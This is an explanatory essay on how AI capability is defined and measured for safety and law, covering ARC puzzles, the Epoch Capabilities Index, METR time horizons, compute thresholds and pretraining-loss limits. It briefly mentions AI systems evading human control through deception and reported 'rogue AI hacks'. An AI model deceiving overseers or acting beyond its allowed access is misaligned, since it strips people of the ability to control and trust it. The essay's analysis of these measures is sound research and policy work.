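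If intelligence means learning efficiently, an unintelligent system could still be dangerous. It could learn very inefficiently and still acquire dangerous skills if its developers gave it enough data. *Intelligence*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, argues that what matters for safety is what a system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. This seems right for a fixed skill, such as giving accurate instructions for making a poison.

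But learning efficiency matters when people fight back. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until it was reprogrammed. People defending a computer network similarly change the conditions an attacker faces by repairing flaws and closing accounts, so an attacker that learns quickly is harder to keep out.

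Buyers mostly pay for skill, and Chollet agrees that performance on a task is the right measure for someone who only wants the task done. Efficient learning is worth more to a buyer whose needs keep changing or who has little data. Chollet's definition also lets the evaluator give the most weight to the tasks buyers care about, which Legg and Hutter's doesn't. But it has the same gap about goals as theirs, because Chollet assumes the system is trying to become good at the task and says he doesn't model why.

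### How AI systems now do on Chollet's tests

Chollet designed a set of grid puzzles, called ARC, that should require only knowledge people are born with, such as a sense of objects and small numbers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

This could mean that AI systems have become more efficient learners, or that developers have put more relevant knowledge into them. Accuracy alone can't show which. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It ran several agents that wrote and tested small programs, and Frieder credits its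 success to many separate choices about design and training. Chollet's formula would count much of that preparation as priors, but the leaderboard doesn't adjust scores for it.

The third version comes closer to measuring efficiency. It consists of games with no stated rules, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the moves an AI system needs when it first encounters a game and compares that count with the number people need. The number of moves stands in for data, time, computing power and risk, but it is a poor measure of computing power because a system can do an enormous amount of calculation between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that one evaluation cost $26,000.

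GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that evaluation, which used the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9% with a different setup, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. The setup also affected the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model scored higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Measured efficiency, like accuracy, therefore depends on elicitation.

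Critics doubt that results like these measure intelligence in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Still, it is harder than it was in 2019 to dismiss the danger assumption by arguing that AI models only repeat what they have memorised.

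### Separating capability, generality and control

In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) argue that a single notion of intelligence mixes up capability, generality and control, which affect risk differently. They plot how often an agent succeeds at tasks of each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve, and generality is how steeply the curve falls. An agent whose curve drops suddenly can do nearly everything up to some level of difficulty, while one whose curve declines gradually fails at some easy tasks.

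Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. Agent P always succeeds up to level 5 and never above it. Agent Q's success rate falls steadily from 100% at level 0 to zero at level 10. The area under each agent's success curve is 5, so they are equally capable, but P is more general. Q succeeds 20% of the time at level 8, where P always fails. Burden and Hernández-Orallo point out that P may therefore be the safer agent if the dangerous tasks are the hard ones. They still generally expect more general systems to be riskier, because the safety of a system that does many things is harder to guarantee.

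These measures depend on the difficulty scale much as Legg and Hutter's depends on the reference machine. If levels 5 to 10 are compressed to half their length, Q's area falls to about 4.4 and P scores higher, but if they are stretched to twice their length, Q's area rises to 6.25 and Q scores higher.

"Control" here means how predictable the agent's own behaviour is, not how well people can direct it. Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate it with a grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a pit it can't leave. An agent that takes nearly the same path each time has high control, and one that wanders at random has very little. Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control means less risk, because the agent is less likely to stray into a pit.

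The argument is weaker than it looks because the paper measures control only in grids where the agent is likely to succeed, and an agent that usually reaches the goal can't often fall into pits. Most of the danger is in the other grids. The paper also accepts that predictability helps only if the agent's goals are acceptable, since an agent could pursue a harmful goal very reliably.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo recognise that a very incompetent system can be dangerous too, though people can often foresee its failures. As capability rises, the worry shifts to unforeseen harms, because people can't fully predict how a system will solve problems they couldn't solve themselves.

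Buyers may care about generality and control as much as capability. Burden and Hernández-Orallo suggest that an automated assistant is more reassuring to own if it works on all the easy tasks. A company choosing between P and Q to answer routine questions would have good reason to choose P, even if Q occasionally solved a problem that P never could.

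## Is capability one quantity or many?

The danger assumption compares more capable systems with less capable ones, so applying it requires a way to rank them. Ranking two systems is easy if one does better at everything, but harder if each does better at some things.

Suppose model X scores 90% on coding and 60% on mathematics, while model Y scores 70% and 85%. If the two subjects count equally, Y wins by 77.5 to 75. If coding counts for 60% of the total, X wins by 78 to 76. X leads whenever the weight on coding is above about 56%, but the scores don't determine what the weight should be. A software company and a physics department could choose different weights, and each could be right about which model is better for its own work.

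Real rankings differ in this way too. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares results on ARC-AGI, the benchmark based on Chollet's grid puzzles, with results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that score higher on the puzzles aren't always more popular with the voters.

Averaging scores also assumes that a percentage point means the same thing on every test. As *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out, someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. The two extra questions could have been easy or extremely hard.

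### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is meant to address both problems. It gives each model one number, based on its scores on a collection of about 40 benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different exams.

The index treats a model's score on a benchmark as the result of the model's capability and two properties of the benchmark:

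expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat for very weak models, rises through the middle and flattens again near 100%.

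Epoch gives ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the calculation goes like this:

1. The model's capability exceeds the difficulty by 150 − 145.4 = 4.6.
2. Multiplying by the slope gives 4.6 × 0.21 ≈ 0.97.
3. e^(−0.97) ≈ 0.38.
4. The expected score is 1 / 1.38 ≈ 0.72, or 72%.

A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25%. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same two models should score 59% and 39% on it.

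The formula can also be used to estimate a model's ECI from its benchmark scores. If one model has been tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%, and another only on WeirdML and scored 59%, both have an estimated ECI of about 150. Epoch can therefore compare models that have never taken the same test, although it publishes an ECI only for models with at least four benchmark scores.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates them all together from the scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* counts models as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Football ratings work despite a similar circularity, in which a strong team is one that beats strong teams.

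Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. In Epoch's figures for December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0, Gemini 3 Flash had 152.9 and GPT-5.2 had 152.0, but their ranges of uncertainty overlapped. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. ARC-AGI would hardly distinguish those two, because the formula predicts scores of 99.8% and 99.3%. An index can keep rising after models have mastered its older benchmarks, but only if someone keeps adding harder ones.

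Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although it doesn't set their weights by hand. It looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. If it added 20 chess benchmarks, chess would matter much more to the result. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can inflate a model's ECI by training it to do well on particular benchmarks.

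It's also unclear whether equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability. Epoch suggests that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the steps comes from modelling assumptions. A differently shaped curve might fit the same scores about as well while stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another. This would hardly affect the models' ranking, but it could affect claims about the speed of progress, such as Epoch's finding that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.

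### Do benchmark scores share a common factor?

A single number summarizes capability well only if models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on the others. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. They report how much of the variance (the spread in scores between models) each one explains.

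Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They found that three factors explained the results better than one did:

| Factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33% |
| Language modelling (predicting text) | 31% |
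| Reasoning | 17% |

The factors weren't independent. Models that were good at comprehension tended to be good at reasoning, with a correlation of 0.51, so some general ability could still underlie all three. But 29 models is a small sample for this method, several were different sizes of the same model, and the statistical fit was poor. The newest model was from January 2023, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

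One of its results is still useful. Larger models tended to do better on all three factors, but models trained to follow instructions did better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. Two abilities can therefore improve together when developers make one change to a model and shift in opposite directions when they make another.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) did a similar analysis with newer models and benchmarks. One component explained about half the variance in benchmark scores. Every benchmark that counted heavily in it had a positive weight, and the weights were fairly similar, such as 0.30 for a set of hard science questions and 0.23 for a software engineering test. One would expect this if most benchmarks partly measure the same thing.

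In what remained, Epoch found a second, much smaller component that favoured models that were good at acting as agents but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The component was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents.

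The general component is strong evidence that scores overlap, but it leaves out half the variance. Some of that half is noise, and some may be real differences in skill. Epoch also estimated many missing scores from similar cases, which may have made the data look more regular than they were.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, a separate analysis, found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank at coding therefore predicts its rank at mathematics fairly well.

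Release dates inflate these correlations, as Epoch acknowledges. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, even if the abilities involved have little to do with each other. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, the fastest runners also tend to know the most words, because older children are better at both, but running speed is a much weaker predictor of vocabulary among ten-year-olds. For a buyer choosing between this year's leading models, the correlations could be much lower.

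### Would the correlation survive a different kind of training?

Epoch offers two explanations for the general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

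In the contingent world, AI abilities are correlated mainly because of how developers have spent their money so far. Similarly, countries with good roads tend to have good hospitals. Good roads might help hospitals a little, but the main reason is that rich countries can pay for both. A government that spent its whole budget on roads could easily end up with excellent roads and terrible hospitals.

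Some AI systems have been very good at only one task, while others have been good at many. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if every improvement spread to everything else. But they might buy this data even if improvements do spread. A better test would be to give models an unusual benchmark they couldn't have seen in training and check whether the general component predicts the results. Outsiders would struggle to run this test because they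 don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual for them.

The answer matters for both assumptions. In the deep world, a high ECI would be a reason to expect dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for. In the contingent world, a developer could build a model with a modest ECI and one very dangerous skill, or one with a high ECI but without that skill. Demand would also matter more in the contingent world, because developers would have to pay for each improvement separately. Epoch expects capabilities would still improve broadly in that world, but only while growth and investment continued.

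Capability is probably somewhere between one quantity and many. But correlations between abilities in general-purpose models from a few companies are poor evidence about a model deliberately trained to be good at one thing.

### Uneven performance

Some AI safety writers deny that AI has anything like an IQ. A person's IQ helps predict how well they will do at other mental tasks. These writers argue that AI abilities have arrived in an order nobody predicted. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and in 2023 the best models passed professional exams but miscounted the letters in a word. Someone who knew only the exam results would have badly overestimated the models' ability to count.

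This is a good reason not to interpret an AI system's test results as if they were a person's. It is a weaker argument against a common factor, which only requires that models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. The following invented scores show the difference:

| | Law exam | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 10% |
| Model B | 75% | 20% |
| Model C | 90% | 30% |
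| Typical person | 40% | 100% |

The three models' scores are perfectly correlated, so a single number can rank them. The person doesn't fit on that scale, because they would rank below Model A on the first test and above Model C on the second. All three models are very uneven by human standards, but they differ from one another along only one dimension.

Language models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still perform unevenly, as the invented scores show, although the *ADELE technical blog* calls it inconsistent to believe both. The blog's stronger point is that the number of factors researchers find depends on which models and benchmarks they include. An analysis based mainly on reasoning and mathematics can't reveal much about the full range of mental tasks.

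*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) analyzes models and people together. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The paper therefore replaces the single scale with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The four-scale version predicts scores left out of the fitting much better than a one-scale version does. Some of this improvement may come from including people, so the result doesn't show that models alone need four scales.

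The results were very uneven as of late August 2026. The best models beat every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. On one chemistry benchmark, the best model scored 81% and the experts 43%. But experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles, and the best agents had only just reached the level of a skilled generalist.

These comparisons rest on scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. The analysis settled on one set of scales only after its authors added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The lead in scientific knowledge also reflects how widely a model can recall facts more than whether it can do research.

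*A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that gave GPT-5 an overall score of 57%, shows the same unevenness within one model. It gives each of ten areas a maximum of ten points:

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
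| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these figures don't describe the best current models, but they show how much an overall score can hide. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the areas equally to reward breadth, but someone who wants an assistant that learns on the job might give memory storage half the total weight. GPT-5's score would fall to about 32% with that weighting, and rise to 63% if memory storage didn't count.

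Adding up the points also lets strengths offset weaknesses. A model with full marks in the other nine areas would score 90% even if it could never remember anything new from one day to the next. That wouldn't matter for some jobs, but it would make the model nearly useless for others.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability with human working time instead of test scores. People with the right skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each task takes. AI agents then try the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the human time to the agent's chance of success. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

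Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, so the agent itself might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or run for a whole day. An employer couldn't necessarily hand over four hours of any job, because the agent fails at half of four-hour tasks and most jobs include kinds of work that weren't tested.

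Hours are easier to understand than ECI points, but they don't measure difficulty evenly. Fithian found little difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a best guess that Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent completes nearly every task, METR has little evidence about where its success rate would drop to half. METR also had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long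 people would take to do them.

The human times are also uncertain because METR averaged only the successful attempts (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). Counting the failed ones makes the tasks look longer and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The trend could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

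In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks for the update. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

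The ECI gives a similar result. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. GPT-6 Astra scores 19 points above GPT-5, which is nearly four doublings. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so this gives about 32 hours, close to a working week. The match is rough, but it suggests that the two measures track something in common.

METR also added open-ended tasks, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

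These results point to a problem that longer tasks won't solve, which is that the abilities easiest to measure are also likely to improve fastest. A computer can check whether a program runs or a calculation is right, so such tasks are convenient both for testing models and for training them by reinforcement learning. Choosing a promising research direction is harder to test and to train, because experts may disagree about the choice and it could take years to find out who was right. A time horizon based on checkable tasks could therefore keep doubling while judgment improved much more slowly.

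Some evidence suggests that AI systems can handle longer tasks on benchmarks than in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal research. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from ECI scores, so conversion errors could explain part of the difference, and the companies may not define a task as METR does. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's current rate, which is a lot for conversion errors alone to explain.

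## Where do laws and AI companies draw the line for "highly capable"?

A law that applies only to highly capable models needs a test for which models qualify. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper written soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, warns that an unclear definition would lead some companies to follow rules that don't apply to them and others to break rules by accident. Legislators and companies have tried tests based on the amount of computation used in training, on how a model compares with its rivals, and on the harm it could help someone do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another, based on how well a model predicts text.

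### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

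Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its benchmark results or number of users.

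California's law, SB 53, sets the threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York adopted California's wording in March 2026, and Illinois uses the same threshold. The three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three define a frontier model by training compute alone, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the definition however capable it is.

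Compute is a practical basis for a threshold because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and regulators can check how much was used. Unlike a benchmark score, compute is also something a developer can estimate before training starts, and so find out early whether the rules will apply.

Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the specific numbers. The Biden administration introduced the 10²⁶ figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, became the first to reach it in February 2025. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule meant for a handful of models could cover hundreds.

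A disclosure from Anthropic suggests that the line also misses models it should catch. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to the forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. California's law also counts later training towards the total.

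In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, sold as Fable and Mythos, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The state laws could therefore cover those models and still leave out others that led the field when they came out. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 may fall below the threshold, even though it was surely more capable than Grok 3, which is above it.

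McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If developers' methods became three times as efficient every year, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Maldonado adds that developers can get a capable model with little computing power by training it to imitate a larger one, and that newer reasoning models use much of their computing power when they answer questions, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

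Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), McCandlish says an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside the rules because their threshold was higher. Pho had already reported in September that SB 53 didn't cover a hack involving OpenAI, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

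David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers and help richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. His estimate is over ten times what McCandlish reports for most of the year's Claude models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Sacks's concern about small developers doesn't depend on his estimate for leading models, and California's revenue test is one way to address it.

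California legislators considered a different remedy in 2024. The May version of SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform about as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. This second test would probably have covered the efficient Claude models, but it would have been awkward to apply. Nobody had released a model that large in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that didn't exist. Legislators later replaced the test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which narrowed the definition.

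*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points to a more basic weakness: compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. Each proxy can fail independently. McCandlish's disclosure is evidence against the first, since it shows that a smaller training run can produce a more capable model than a larger one, but it doesn't show whether more capable models are more dangerous.

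### Comparison with the best models

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition doesn't mention compute, and exceeding the 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The wording is close to the British government's definition of frontier AI, and both appeal to legislators because they contain no number that could go out of date.

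It also shifts as the field advances, so a model can drop out of the category while remaining just as able to help someone make a weapon. The definition can also be too broad. In 2019 it would have included GPT-2, because hardly any language model was better, even though GPT-2 often lost track of its own story after a few paragraphs.

This affects the compute presumption too. A developer whose model passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 might have struggled to show then that it was less capable than the most advanced models. By 2026 the same argument would be much easier to make. The Commission can change the compute threshold, and the Act mentions better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so, but the comparison would still shift as the most advanced models improve.

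A moving line makes more sense if the concern is about unfamiliar abilities. Developers can't fully predict what a new leading model will be able to do, whereas researchers and attackers have had time to explore older ones. The newest models may therefore deserve extra testing, even when nobody has found a dangerous capability in them. Older models could still be harmful, but this is a reason to test the newest ones first.

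The wording doesn't specify how close to the best a model has to be. A strict reading of "match or exceed" could exclude a model that is slightly behind on every benchmark. It's also unclear whether a model that leads in coding but trails in mathematics would qualify.

### Danger thresholds

The 2023 executive order's second definition was based on harm. It covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but AI companies use similar thresholds in their own safety policies.

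The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could have done using the tools available in 2021.

To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests that it can easily repeat on many versions of a model. It can then do more detailed work, such as asking outside experts to probe the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends a classification to the company's leaders, who make the decision.

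OpenAI's use of a fixed 2021 baseline is sensible. If it instead compared each new model with the tools available at its release, those tools would include earlier models. Each model could then add too little to cross the line, even if together they made weapons far easier to build.

The word "meaningful" is hard to apply. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure without the model and 25% can with it. One reviewer might call this a large change because the success rate more than doubled, while another might point out that most novices still fail. Testers also can't ask anyone to build a real weapon, so they test separate steps or harmless substitutes and have to judge what the results imply about the whole task.

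Companies often make this decision under uncertainty. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer, as High capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the extra safeguards as a precaution.

Danger thresholds come closest of these tests to what safety researchers worry about, but they cover only the harms that someone thought to list. They also let a company judge a product it wants to sell. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require audits and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has already begun working with such evaluators. Embedded evaluators could check how a company reached its decision, but they would still have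 to decide what counts as meaningful help.

### Pretraining loss

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Later training, including reinforcement learning, makes it better at tasks such as writing code and answering questions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text before that later training.

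To calculate a model's average loss, a tester looks at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the probabilities for three tokens were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, taking the base-2 logarithm of each and dropping the minus sign gives 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average loss is 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average, here 2² = 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. An ideal compression program using the model's predictions would also need an average of 2 bits per token to store the text, which is why researchers describe good predictors as good compressors.

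In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposes this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on very large amounts of data. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

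OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code and published the results as log-perplexity, another name for the loss. overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These differences look small. If the figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 about 47%.

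Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a pretraining loss between about 0.70 and 0.68, which OpenAI could reach soon. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the published figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the faster rate, OpenAI's next model would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four.

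OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also hopes that companies will agree on common limits, which he writes would be wise and would help ensure safety and control (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But companies don't know in advance which capabilities a given limit would hold back. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as remarking that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Researchers can see in hindsight that new mathematics arrived at about 0.76, but they can't tell from this what will arrive at 0.70.

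Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises OpenAI for publishing its data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

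| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of about 0.279 on the company's scale, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

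Outsiders can't fully check the scores on Anthropic's index. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its results aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. But this hardly affects the main conclusion. OpenAI built o1 and o3 to reason through problems step by step, and they were far better at mathematics and coding than GPT-4o.

Kaplan also worries about gaming. A company could make its loss look worse by changing how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or using test data in a different format from the training data. These changes need not weaken the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so faking a poor one would cost a company almost nothing. To get a poor score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which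 auditors are more likely to catch.

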